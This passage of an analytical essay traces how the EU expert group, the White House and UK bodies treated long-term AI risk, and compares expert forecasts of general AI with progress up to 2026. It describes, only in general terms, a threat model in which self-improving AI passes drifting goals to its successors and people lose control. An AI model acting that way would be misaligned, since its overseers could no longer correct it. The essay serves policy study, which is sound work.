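- **Self-improving general AI.** Without supervision, a general AI might develop a more powerful generation of general AI. The group warned that such a system could lose its alignment with human values even if its designers had carefully built those values in, because nothing guaranteed that its goals would survive the process.

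In the last of these footnotes, the AI HLEG explained why such a machine might do harm, which the White House and Lords reports had not done. For example, engineers might build a general AI, A, and check its goals thoroughly. A might then design a more powerful successor, B, and B might design C, with nobody supervising. If A reproduced its goals slightly wrongly in B, C would inherit the mistake and might add another. The 2016 US research plan had left out separate successors of this kind.

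To prevent a misunderstanding, the group also wrote that the danger did not apply to current AI or to systems that gradually improve their internal models from experience. This would exclude, for example, a spam filter that learns from each day's messages.

Grouping the three examples probably made the section easier to attack, because a reader who found machine consciousness absurd could easily reject all three. The examples raise different concerns. With a conscious machine, the main worry is harm to the machine, which might remain fully under human control. A moral agent might behave admirably and still leave nobody to blame when something went wrong. Only the third example is mainly about a system whose goals drift away from those of its makers.

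The AI HLEG asked for investment in "minimizing epistemic indeterminacy" about long-term risks, or in plainer words, for money to find out more about them. Some simple arithmetic shows why that might be sensible even if the risks are improbable. Let p be the probability of a harm, H its size and C the cost of a precaution that would prevent it. The precaution is worth taking if

p × H > C

or, equivalently, if p is greater than C/H. If the harm is a thousand times as large as the cost, the threshold is 0.1 percent. An expert who puts p at 0.01 percent should then reject the precaution, and one who puts it at 5 percent should adopt it, although both consider the harm unlikely. Research that narrowed the gap between them would be valuable. The White House report had held that the right policy was almost the same whatever the value of p, which would make such research much less useful.

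In the draft, the group suggested that some long-term risks might be "black swans", events so rare that perhaps nobody has ever observed one, and added in a footnote that scientific methods cannot compute their probability. If so, the group had no firm basis for suggesting that the probability was very low, and more research might not narrow the range of estimates much. Research could still help by making precautions easier or more effective, for example by finding ways to keep an AI system's goals stable.

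A few of the draft's ordinary requirements would also apply to more capable systems. The group wrote in the second chapter that the more autonomy a system has, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. It also wanted developers to ensure that AI keeps behaving as intended when feedback becomes sparse, a problem the Future of Humanity Institute had raised with the White House in 2016.

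### What remained in April 2019

The final guidelines keep a subsection on long-term concerns, but it is only four sentences long.

| Element | Draft, December 2018 | Final version, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Position | First chapter, with the ethical principles | Last section, among examples of opportunities and concerns |
| Disagreement | A notice that the subsection was "highly controversial" | A footnote: some accept the examples, many find them unrealistic |
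| Likelihood | Perhaps very low | Not stated |
| Examples | Three, in the main text | Only in the footnote, which adds superintelligence |
| Why each might be dangerous | Explained in three footnotes | Not explained |
| Request | Resources to reduce uncertainty | "Regular assessments" |

In the four sentences, the group repeated that AI was still confined to particular domains, but said that one could hypothesise certain long-term concerns. It advised keeping these concerns in mind because of unknown unknowns and black swans. It called for regular assessments, given the high possible impact and the uncertain course of development.

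The loss of the explanations matters most, because someone who reads only the final version learns that experts disagree about general AI, but not what some of them fear. "Many" members or researchers may well have found the examples unrealistic, but the group did not say how many, or whether they thought general AI was impossible, too distant to matter, or harmless. These views would call for different responses.

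The final text is less dismissive than the draft in that the group no longer called the concerns speculative or suggested that they were very improbable. It also named superintelligence, which it had not done in section 5.5 of the draft. The request for assessments also has merit, because recurring assessments can keep taking account of new evidence after a single research grant would have ended. But the group did not say who should carry out the assessments, how often, or what should happen if one gave cause for alarm.

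The final guidelines keep the subsection in the main text, with a footnote attached, but some of the coverage overstated the cut. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, an article published in English by the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, reported that the section had "disappeared completely" and that only a hint in a footnote was left. Thomas Metzinger, the philosopher who had proposed a ban on research into conscious machines in his 2018 essay for the European Parliament, made a similar mistake. In an opinion piece for the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he wrote that the guidelines "ignore long-term risks".

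Häggström (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, quotes a more accurate sentence from the same piece, in which Metzinger complains that the "genuine normative substance" on long-term risks had been destroyed. The draft included safety conditions for research on self-improving AI and a request for resources. The subsection in the final version sets no definite task for researchers, companies or governments.

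### The public comments

The consultation ran for six weeks and closed on 1 February 2019, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer who coordinated the expert group at the Commission, described the response in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). She called general AI and artificial moral agents the "most blatant example" of a subject on which the comments conflicted. People disagreed about whether the guidelines should include these concerns and how to describe them. Some also found the draft too negative in tone, while others found it too optimistic.

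Individual organisations made both complaints in their submissions. The Center for Data Innovation (2019), a technology policy think tank, warned that a negative tone could put European students off careers in AI. It had no objection to discussing legitimate concerns, but did not want the group to "encourage alarmists to delay progress". It also argued that the EU would have little influence over AI ethics worldwide unless it led in developing and adopting the technology. The EKD Brussels Office (2019), which represents Germany's Protestant churches, thought the draft was too friendly to business. It pointed out that the group had given concrete examples of AI's opportunities but described the risks only in general terms, and asked the group to name the risks more explicitly.

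Both arguments concern AI's risks in general, and neither settles what to do about general AI. The think tank's concern about recruitment is partly reasonable, because Europe would need trained researchers to make AI safe as well as profitable. But losing a few students would matter little if the warnings were correct, so the argument works only if one has already judged them wrong.

Some organisations that worried about AI paid less attention to the long-term concerns. The European Humanist Federation's *EHF comments on EU ethical guidelines for artificial intelligence* lists four of the draft's critical threats (identification without consent, covert AI, mass citizen scoring and autonomous weapons) but leaves out the fifth, the long-term concerns. The federation had noticed that this part of the draft was controversial within the expert group, and hoped that members with strong economic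 interests would not make the guidelines less comprehensive.

In their submission, *CSER Advice to EU High-Level Expert Group on AI*, Avin and Belfield of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk did not take up section 5.5, although the centre might have been expected to defend it. They drew mostly on the 2018 report about malicious uses of AI and recommended ways to stop criminals, terrorists and hostile states from exploiting the technology. They also criticised the "robot apocalypse" and the story that automation brings only benefits as equally misleading.

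Several of Avin and Belfield's proposals would nevertheless be useful against loss of control. They wanted mathematical proofs that a system will operate as intended, teams of experts who attack a system to find its flaws, and security features built into AI chips. They also suggested that governments might monitor the hardware, talent, code and data that go into AI, as they already monitor nuclear materials. That information would help a government notice an attempt to build general AI. The centre may have thought such measures would be adopted more easily if presented as protection against criminals, though Avin and Belfield did not say so.

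The draft listed robustness and safety among its ten requirements, and Avin and Belfield also asked the group to keep the two separate. Robustness meant that a system could withstand errors and attacks, while safety meant that it did not harm its users or surroundings. They gave the example of a bridge, which needs both. The group instead merged them into a single requirement, "technical robustness and safety", when it reduced the ten requirements to seven.

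Olle Häggström, who had written one of the essays on fear of AI for the European Parliament, commented on the draft in January 2019. He later worked with Metzinger on some passages for the guidelines, but the group did not adopt them.

These few responses cannot show what most of the 500 commenters thought, but they suggest that section 5.5 had few organised defenders, since even a centre devoted to existential risk wrote about other matters in its submission.

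### The argument among the members

The group had 52 members. In slides for a European Parliament event on 19 March, Metzinger (2019) counted 23 from companies (44 percent), 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Klöver and Fanta included representatives of industry associations, which raised the industry total to 26, half the group. Metzinger noted that only four members were philosophers and called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated". He listed general AI and artificial consciousness among the issues the group had not resolved.

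His main evidence of industry's influence concerned a different part of the text. He told Klöver and Fanta that the group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who worked on algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. They held workshops and proposed several, including autonomous weapons research and citizen scoring. Industry representatives then pressed the group to remove the term. Another member, Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, gave a similar account and named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the lobby association Digitaleurope, as the leading opponent. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

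It is less clear that industry was responsible for the cuts to the long-term section. The only opponents Klöver and Fanta name are two academics, the AI ethics researcher Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi. According to the article, both threatened to withdraw if the concerns remained in the document. Klöver and Fanta also mention that Floridi had recently been willing to join a Google ethics board, but that is not evidence of his motive here. They quote neither academic, and neither appears to have publicly confirmed or explained the threat.

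A threat to leave from Floridi and Dignum would have been hard for the group to ignore. The draft took its five ethical principles from AI4People, a project whose 2018 paper had Floridi as first author and Dignum as a co-author. The group would have struggled to present those principles as widely shared if two of the people who had proposed them had just left.

Klöver and Fanta report only that opponents thought the section went too far. That view was defensible. The group wanted to give practical advice to people who develop, deploy or use AI, and a hospital that buys diagnostic software can do nothing about self-improving general AI. The group had also admitted that it had no accepted theory of consciousness and no way to calculate the probability of a black swan. A member might reasonably have feared that passages on suffering machines would make a document about privacy and discrimination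 easier to ridicule.

The argument about practicality does not hold for all AI practitioners. Smuha records that the guidelines define practitioners to include organisations that do research. Several laboratories in Europe and elsewhere were trying to build general AI, and advice to supervise a system that designs its own successor would have been relevant to them, though not to the hospital.

By contrast, Smuha found that divisions over the most controversial points, including general AI, often did not follow the interests that members represented. Nearly everyone accepted that assessing long-term risks was important, but they disagreed about whether general AI and artificial moral agents were examples. The final text closely matches this, since the main passage calls for assessments and the footnote deals with the examples.

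The group's rules encouraged that kind of solution. Members were supposed to adopt documents by consensus and vote only if they could not reach it. Any member could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion. According to Smuha, nobody did, although the first page notes that members did not necessarily agree with every statement. Dignum and Floridi therefore signed a document that still mentioned long-term concerns. If the report of their threat is accurate, they probably objected to the draft's examples and how it presented them, but could accept a general request for assessments.

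Both main witnesses had a stake in the story. Smuha had helped to run the process and defended it against several criticisms in the same article, while Metzinger had lost the argument. Metzinger also exaggerated at times. He complained that every ethical principle had become negotiable, but the final guidelines state that some fundamental rights are absolute and that nobody should weigh them against other goals. The two accounts are still compatible, since companies could have removed the red lines while a mixture of academics and others cut back the long-term section.

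Smuha ended by calling AI a tool like any other and arguing that if people are intelligent enough to create it, they must be intelligent enough to govern it. The missing footnote describes how control could fail even when the designers are careful.

Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group, wrote in *AI HLEG publishes Ethics Guidlines* (2019) that he was proud to have contributed to the guidelines. Metzinger wrote in *Ethics washing made in Europe* that they were a compromise he was not proud of, but still the best document on the subject in the world.

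### The promised assessments

The guidelines were not well suited to a request to assess general AI, because most of their advice is for people who work with a particular AI system. A company that sells image recognition software, for example, has no reason to investigate what general AI might do in thirty years. The group's second document, *Policy and Investment Recommendations*, published on 26 June 2019, was a better place for the request because it addressed the European institutions and member states, which had the money and authority to arrange regular assessments.

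Smuha describes a set of recommendations about systems that already existed or soon would. The group wanted the EU to consider binding rules on the "critical concerns" listed in the guidelines. For systems that could significantly affect people's lives, it also proposed considering a legal duty to make them traceable, open to audit and subject to checks before use. Her examples of where the group wanted new rules are the surveillance and scoring of citizens, AI systems that identify themselves as machines, and people's right to know how AI has influenced government decisions. The proposal on critical concerns might in theory also cover the long-term concerns, since the guidelines list them under the same heading as citizen scoring and autonomous weapons, but she mentions no plan for assessing general AI.

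When the Commission welcomed the guidelines on 8 April, it endorsed the seven requirements and encouraged organisations to follow them, but the call for regular assessments of long-term concerns is not one of the seven. The Commission then arranged for organisations to test the guidelines' checklist from June to December 2019, and the group published a revised checklist in July 2020. The Commission lists this work as the follow-up to the guidelines. It lists no assessment of long-term concerns, and there is no sign that the group or the Commission carried one out.

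The revision of the checklist would have been a natural occasion to reassess the prospects for general AI, since the group had called its draft a "living document" that needed regular updates as technology and knowledge advanced. But organisations tested the checklist on the AI they had, so their feedback was much more likely to reveal an unclear question about privacy than a change in those prospects.

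Metzinger had suggested a more permanent arrangement. He wanted the EU to spend an eighth of its AI research budget on studying the technology's ethics, according to Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation*. In his slides, he proposed a European ethics hub and a network across universities, so that academics could continue the debate with less influence from industry. The hub could have carried out the assessments, though he did not propose it specifically for that purpose.

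In February 2020 the Commission's white paper on AI proposed a different kind of assessment, in which developers would have to show that high-risk products met certain standards before selling them in Europe. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, Metzinger and Coeckelbergh considered this the white paper's strongest proposal but objected to limiting it to high-risk sectors, because products from other sectors might turn out to be harmful in unexpected uses or only in the medium term. The draft guidelines had called for safety conditions to apply even earlier, while self-improving AI was still being researched and before there was a product to sell.

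## Expert forecasts of general AI and what happened

Officials who called general AI remote usually cited expert opinion but seldom cited surveys of experts, although several existed by 2016. Most of these surveys asked AI researchers to name the years by which they thought a capability had a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of existing. The answers support the view that general AI was probably decades away, but not the White House's stronger claim that it would not come sooner.

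### The survey behind the 2040 date

The National Science and Technology Council's report gave only one survey figure, an even chance of general AI by 2040, and cited Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) for it in a footnote. Nick Bostrom was the best-known academic who feared superintelligence, but the report linked such fears to science fiction and industry leaders.

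In 2012 and 2013 Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups:

- people who had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI (43 of 88 replied)
- people who attended two conferences on general AI in Oxford in 2012 (72 of 111)
- members of the Greek AI association (26 of about 250)
- the 100 most cited living authors in AI (29 replied)

Of the 549 people asked, 170 (31 percent) replied. They estimated when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median answers were 2022 for a 10 percent chance, 2040 for 50 percent and 2075 for 90 percent.

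Müller and Bostrom also asked what such machines would mean for humanity in the long run. On average, respondents gave a 13 percent chance to a bad outcome and 18 percent to an extremely bad one, described in the questionnaire as an existential catastrophe. The most cited authors gave catastrophe an 8 percent chance, while people from the general AI conferences gave it 24 percent.

The council added that 80 percent of respondents believed general AI would eventually exist, a figure Müller and Bostrom do not report. The council may have derived it from the 16.5 percent who said the probability would never reach 90 percent, but saying that is different from believing general AI will never exist. Only 4.1 percent said the probability would never reach 50 percent.

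### What a median hides

From 2016, the 2040 date was

2040 − 2016 = 24 years

away. That is just long enough to count as "decades", but it is the year by which the typical respondent thought general AI as likely as not. Much of the probability fell earlier. If the chance rose in a straight line from 10 percent in 2022 to 50 percent in 2040, then by 2036, twenty years after the White House report, it would have reached

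10 + 40 × (2036 − 2022)/(2040 − 2022) ≈ 41 percent

The 29 most cited authors gave later median dates, 2024 for a 10 percent chance and 2050 for a 50 percent chance. The same calculation puts their estimate at about 28 percent by 2036. The method is crude because probability need not rise steadily and the medians for 10 and 50 percent may come from different people. Still, neither figure fits the phrase "very unlikely" in the council's covering letter.

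The council had some grounds for discounting the survey. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, pointed out that only the 29 most cited authors were leading experts in AI, and the largest group of respondents came from conferences on general AI. People who attend such conferences are unlikely to think general AI is unachievable. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a veteran critic of AI, refused to answer and called the questionnaire "biased". Müller and Bostrom asked 28 other non-respondents again but got only three more responses, too few to show whether the majority who had not replied disagreed.

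The survey's definition was also easier to meet than the council's. A machine could do most professions as well as a typical worker and still fall short of a person at some cognitive tasks, so respondents might have given later dates for general AI as the council defined it. But the council presented 2040 as a date for "human-level General AI" without mentioning the difference.

### The machine learning researchers of 2016

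Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) used a better sample in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They invited everyone who had published at the two leading machine learning conferences of 2015, and 352 of 1,634 people (21 percent) replied. Respondents answered in May and June 2016, while the White House was holding its workshops. The results appeared only in May 2017, too late for the White House report but early enough for the Lords committee and the EU expert group.

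This survey used a much harder target, machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 10 percent chance of such machines within nine years (by 2025) and a 50 percent chance within 45 years (by 2061). Grace and colleagues give a 90 percent date only for a related question, when machines could take over every occupation, and the median answer was 200 years.

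The median respondent gave a 10 percent chance to a bad long-run outcome and 5 percent to an extremely bad one, such as human extinction. The questionnaire also included a summary of Stuart Russell's argument about why highly advanced AI might be dangerous. Seventy percent of respondents thought the argument raised a problem of at least moderate importance, but 63 percent thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field.

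These answers support the White House's position better than the source it cited. Many researchers took the danger seriously but thought other work was more valuable at the time, which is close to the council's view. However, 48 percent of respondents wanted society to give research on minimising AI's risks a higher priority than it did then, and only 12 percent wanted a lower one.

### Whether "consensus" was fair

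It was fair to say that most experts' central estimate was decades away. Every group in these surveys gave a 50 percent date of 2040 or later. Walsh, whom the Lords cited on how distant superintelligence was, ran his own survey in 2017. The median date was 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists.

Calling superintelligence speculative would have been easier to defend a decade earlier. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research, the organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. About four in five of the 123 respondents chose "more than 50 years" or "never", according to results that Müller and Bostrom later published.

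But the council ruled out an early arrival, rather than giving a central estimate, when it wrote that general AI "will not be achieved for at least decades", and the surveys show no consensus on that point. The typical respondent in 2012–13 saw a 10 percent chance by 2022, and in the combined forecast of 2016 the same chance came by 2025. Forecasts also differed by region. In the 2016 survey, people who had taken their first degree in Asia reached 50 percent after 30 years, and those from North America after 74. A council in Washington that consulted mostly American researchers would have heard unusually late dates.

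Machines that met the definitions had not arrived by either 10 percent date, 2022 or 2025. Neither date was a failed prediction, because someone who gives an event a 10 percent chance expects it not to happen.

### How the dates moved

The central estimate then hardly changed for six years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang et al., 2022) reports a survey from late 2019 with almost the same result as in 2016. The estimate changed much more between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al.) reports surveys from both years that repeated the 2016 questions.

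| Survey | Replies | Target | 10 percent | 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 (31%) | Most professions | 2022 | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 (21%) | Every task | 2025 | 2061 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 (20%) | Every task, or almost every task | – | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | 738 (17%) | Every task | 2029 | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | Every task | 2027 | 2047 |

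The 50 percent date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and by thirteen years in the next fourteen months. Anyone relying on the surveys for early signs of change would have seen little before the large shift. This is a good argument for repeating such surveys often, as the council had wanted officials to do.

Respondents' concern about the outcome grew less than their forecast dates shifted. The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023, though 38 percent of respondents in 2023 put it at 10 percent or more. The share who wanted safety research to have higher priority rose from about half in 2016 to 70 percent in 2023.

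All these dates depend heavily on how the question was worded. In 2023 half of the respondents named the year by which they expected a given probability, and the other half gave the probability for a given year. Logically, the two versions should produce the same forecast, but the first group reached 50 percent in 17 years and the second in 34. Asking about occupations instead of tasks had an even larger effect. The 50 percent date for automating every occupation was 2116, about seventy years after the date for every task, although occupations are made up of tasks. Grace and colleagues take such gaps as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts.

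I would therefore put little weight on whether a survey says 2047 or 2060.

 The direction of change is more trustworthy, because the wording stayed the same from one survey to the next.

### The forecasts of 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. The institute defined general AI as a commercial system that outperforms 90 percent of professionals on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

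The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. Combining the two answers gives a rough overall chance by 2039 of

0.80 × 0.25 = 20 percent

Superforecasters gave a median of 2047. These are cautious numbers for 2026, and they would not have embarrassed the White House in 2016.

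Other forecasters expected much faster progress. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI scenarios, forecast when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. His median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the group's dates moved slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Automated coding is a narrower goal than general AI, so his date and the panel's can both be right.

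Past accuracy does not show which forecasters to believe about general AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that both groups had underestimated progress on three well-known tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a different set of forecasters who predicted results on most AI research benchmarks well, and half of them expected human-level AI by 2030. But predicting next year's test scores is much easier than predicting when machines will match people at everything. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five kinds of expert and found that every group had moved its dates earlier and that none seemed especially reliable.

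### Mathematics before laundry

The 2016 survey also asked about 32 specific milestones, which are easier to check. Respondents expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee by about 2022. They expected AI to match the best students in the Putnam, an American university mathematics competition, in about 2050, and to routinely and independently prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals in about 2059.

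Major AI results in mathematics came years earlier than experts had expected. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. One of them, the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, was proved with AI in November 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by djbinder, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results.

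Whether AI has fully met the 2016 milestone is still debatable. The milestone required AI to think of the theorems and prove them autonomously, but people had posed the famous problems long before. People also guided some of the work. Radar Digital reported in December 2026 that the mathematician Carlo Pagano had guided the Google DeepMind agents that proved a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. Even so, the forecast of 2059 for results of this quality was far too late.

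Folding laundry, by contrast, proved harder than experts had expected. In 2023 researchers still expected machines to match a shop employee at it only within the next ten years. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with 2016, 15 had later forecast dates. Experts had misjudged which abilities would be hard, rather than simply being too cautious, and a policy that waited for robots to do housework would have missed the progress in mathematics.

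### Paid work, software and AI research

Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025 to test AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for. An agent succeeds on a project if its work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its model Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 percent, about sixteen times the earlier rate but still less than half.

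AI has progressed at a similar pace in programming. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the longest programming tasks a model can complete 80 percent of the time, based on how many hours they take a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours when the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on 20 April 2026, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened, METR published a result of 3.1 hours, which covered about five-sixths of the expected rise.

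Useful work can be judged by more than its length. *FrontierCode 2.0*, a test that the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, measures whether a project's maintainer would accept an AI system's changes. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent, so maintainers would have rejected about half of its changes or asked for more work.

The automation of AI research matters most for an intelligence explosion, and the evidence on it is mixed. In 2016, survey respondents expected the AI researcher's job to be fully automated in 80 to 124 years, depending on where they had studied. By October 2026, AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code. But people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, and the company saw no significant acceleration in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu,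 a senior executive at the company, said in an interview that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless AI had become an important source of progress without yet making progress faster.

AI seems to be better at solving a defined research problem than at choosing one. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents try to reduce ten measurable faults in small models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. In *TASTE*, from the same month, Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to pick the better of two safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people and 50 percent for random guessing.

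### Scoring the White House's three signs

The researchers who advised the White House in 2016 named three signs that general AI might be approaching. By December 2026, two had largely appeared. The third, success at broad and loosely structured tasks, had appeared in computer work but not in housecleaning robots, the White House's example.

Robots have improved. In November 2026 Google DeepMind described a humanoid that picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. But a production line is far more orderly than a family kitchen, and housecleaning involves dozens of jobs besides picking things up and packing them. An official who watched only for a housecleaning robot would have concluded that little had changed, even though a single model can write software, prove theorems and complete a large minority of varied freelance projects on a computer.

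The clearest success is the unification of methods. Müller and Bostrom asked which of 14 named approaches, from logic-based systems to swarm intelligence, would contribute most to human-level machines. Cognitive science came first with 48 percent, and artificial neural networks received 40 percent. By 2026 large neural networks trained on vast amounts of data had become the dominant method for language, images, programming and much of mathematics, which had once needed separate techniques. They were also moving into robotics. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

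Ordinary chatbots can also now do what the White House council gave as an example of transfer learning, such as translating Chinese into French and writing poetry in Russian. It is less clear how much of this is transfer, because their training text already includes all three languages. The humanoid test is better evidence of transfer because its models were built mainly for language.

These signs were meant to show only that general AI might be coming. But they do show that the Lords' 2018 description of the field, "little to no progress", is out of date.

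### What depends on the definition

The theorems, freelance projects and code are real, but whether the systems that produced them count as general AI depends on the standard used.

Current AI systems clearly do not meet the standard of the Grace surveys, which requires machines to beat people at every task, including physical ones such as wiring a house. They also appear to fall short of the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, which requires outperforming most professionals on 90 percent of tasks in every office job. A model that matches professionals on 41 percent of freelance projects is far from that, although the two measures differ.

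The argument is closer under the White House's definition, which required a system at least as capable as "a person" across the full range of cognitive tasks. If "a person" means one ordinary adult, the best models of 2026 are already ahead on a great many tasks. Very few individuals could complete 41 percent of a varied set of professional projects, and almost nobody could prove a famous conjecture. But because the definition covers the full range of tasks, a model that reliably fails at even a few everyday ones would not meet it.

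The council's forecast has therefore not been disproved. "At least decades" from October 2016 means 2036 at the earliest, and the expert panel of spring 2026 still thought general AI was more likely than not to arrive after that year. However, the panel finished answering on 11 May, months before the Riemann hypothesis was resolved.

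## How the US, UK and EU judged the risk from 2020 to 2026

Between 2021 and 2023, the UK, the US and the EU each accepted in an official text that people might lose control of advanced AI. The US revoked its main measure within fifteen months. UK ministers still described superintelligence as a matter of debate in January 2026, ten months before their prime minister warned of a dangerous tipping point. Only the EU responded with lasting legal duties for the companies that build the most powerful models.

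### The UK's sentence of 2021

The UK government's *National AI Strategy* of September 2021 said that the government took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. The government's 2018 reply to the Lords committee on AI had not discussed superintelligence.

The next paragraph of the strategy covers dangers "here and now", such as deepfakes and attacks on infrastructure. The last two of the governance chapter's ten actions concern the longer term. The government would coordinate work across departments to assess long-term AI safety, and work with national security officials and researchers to prevent catastrophic risks. Neither action had a deadline, although a white paper on regulation, in the same list, was due by early 2022. The UK government also wanted to monitor AI progress in a "more precise and timely" way, much as the White House council had recommended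 in 2016.

Ministers did not explain what had changed their minds, but some outsiders had been pressing them to look further ahead. In January 2021 Simon Beard of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk complained to a Lords committee on risk planning that the national security risk assessment covered only the immediate future (transcript, House of Lords, *Risk Assessment and Risk Planning*, 2021). He said technological risks needed immediate action, even though they would not reach their full extent for years. He also objected that the assessment was classified, so outside researchers could not check it properly.

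Stephen Cave of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought it a mistake to list AI as a single hazard alongside flooding. He suggested that a committee studying the steam engine 200 years earlier might have tried to stop engines exploding and missed the industrialisation of warfare. Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the Lords inquiry into AI, sat on the committee that heard this evidence. The following month, in its *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the government told him that it took seriously the message that there was "no room for complacency" about AI. This does not prove where the sentence on general AI came from.

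### Bletchley and the move to "frontier" AI

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made it much harder for governments to put off the subject of superintelligence. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That October Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said in a speech that in the most extreme cases humanity might lose control of AI completely, through superintelligence. He added that people did not need to be "losing sleep" over this and that some experts thought it would never happen. Both points had been reasons for deferral in the earlier documents, but Sunak also announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models.

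A week later the UK hosted a summit at Bletchley Park. The EU and 28 countries, including the US and China, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and of possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They considered it especially urgent to understand these risks better.

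The declaration does not mention superintelligence, general AI or extinction. It covers "frontier" AI, chiefly general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. Another UK government paper, on scenarios for AI in 2030, explains why this might be a better category. A model's risks depend on what it can do and how people use it, so it could be "risky without being an AGI". Officials who accept this can act without first deciding when general AI will arrive.

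The Bletchley Declaration was not binding. Its signatories promised to cooperate on research and encouraged developers to be open about how they measured dangerous capabilities. The UK institute relied on companies to give it access to their models. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, and Clement-Jones later complained that the change muddled two distinct concepts. But the institute kept working on loss of control. By January 2026 it had tested more than 30 advanced models and was running a project that would distribute up to £15 million for research on keeping AI controllable.

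### The hope that concern would fade

Three months after Bletchley, the House of Lords communications committee published *Large Language Models and Generative AI* (2024), which examined long-term risk in much more detail than peers had in 2018. It defined a catastrophic risk as one that might kill more than 1,000 people or cost tens of billions of pounds, and dealt with existential risk separately. It described how people might lose control by gradually handing decisions to systems they no longer understood, or because a system pursued goals that conflicted with human welfare.

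The committee concluded that existential risks were almost certain not to materialise within three years and highly likely not to within ten. It wrote that "we hope concerns about existential risk will decline" as understanding grows and responsible development increases. It said the government should monitor every eventuality, but that this "must not distract it" from AI's opportunities and more limited immediate risks.

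The committee repeated the distraction argument of 2018, but it now worried about lost opportunities as well as existing harms. Its chair, Baroness Stowell, warned against missing a potential "AI goldrush" out of caution about "far-off and improbable risks". The law firm Burges Salmon quotes her comment in *Large language models and generative AI*, its summary of the report.

The committee's probabilities are hard to interpret. It called the chance of existential risk "remote", which means 5 percent or less on the scale British intelligence analysts use. But it also called it "highly likely" that no existential disaster would happen within ten years. On the same scale that means 80 to 90 percent, which leaves a 10 to 20 percent chance of disaster. The committee can hardly have meant that, since such a chance would justify far more than monitoring. It probably used the terms loosely.

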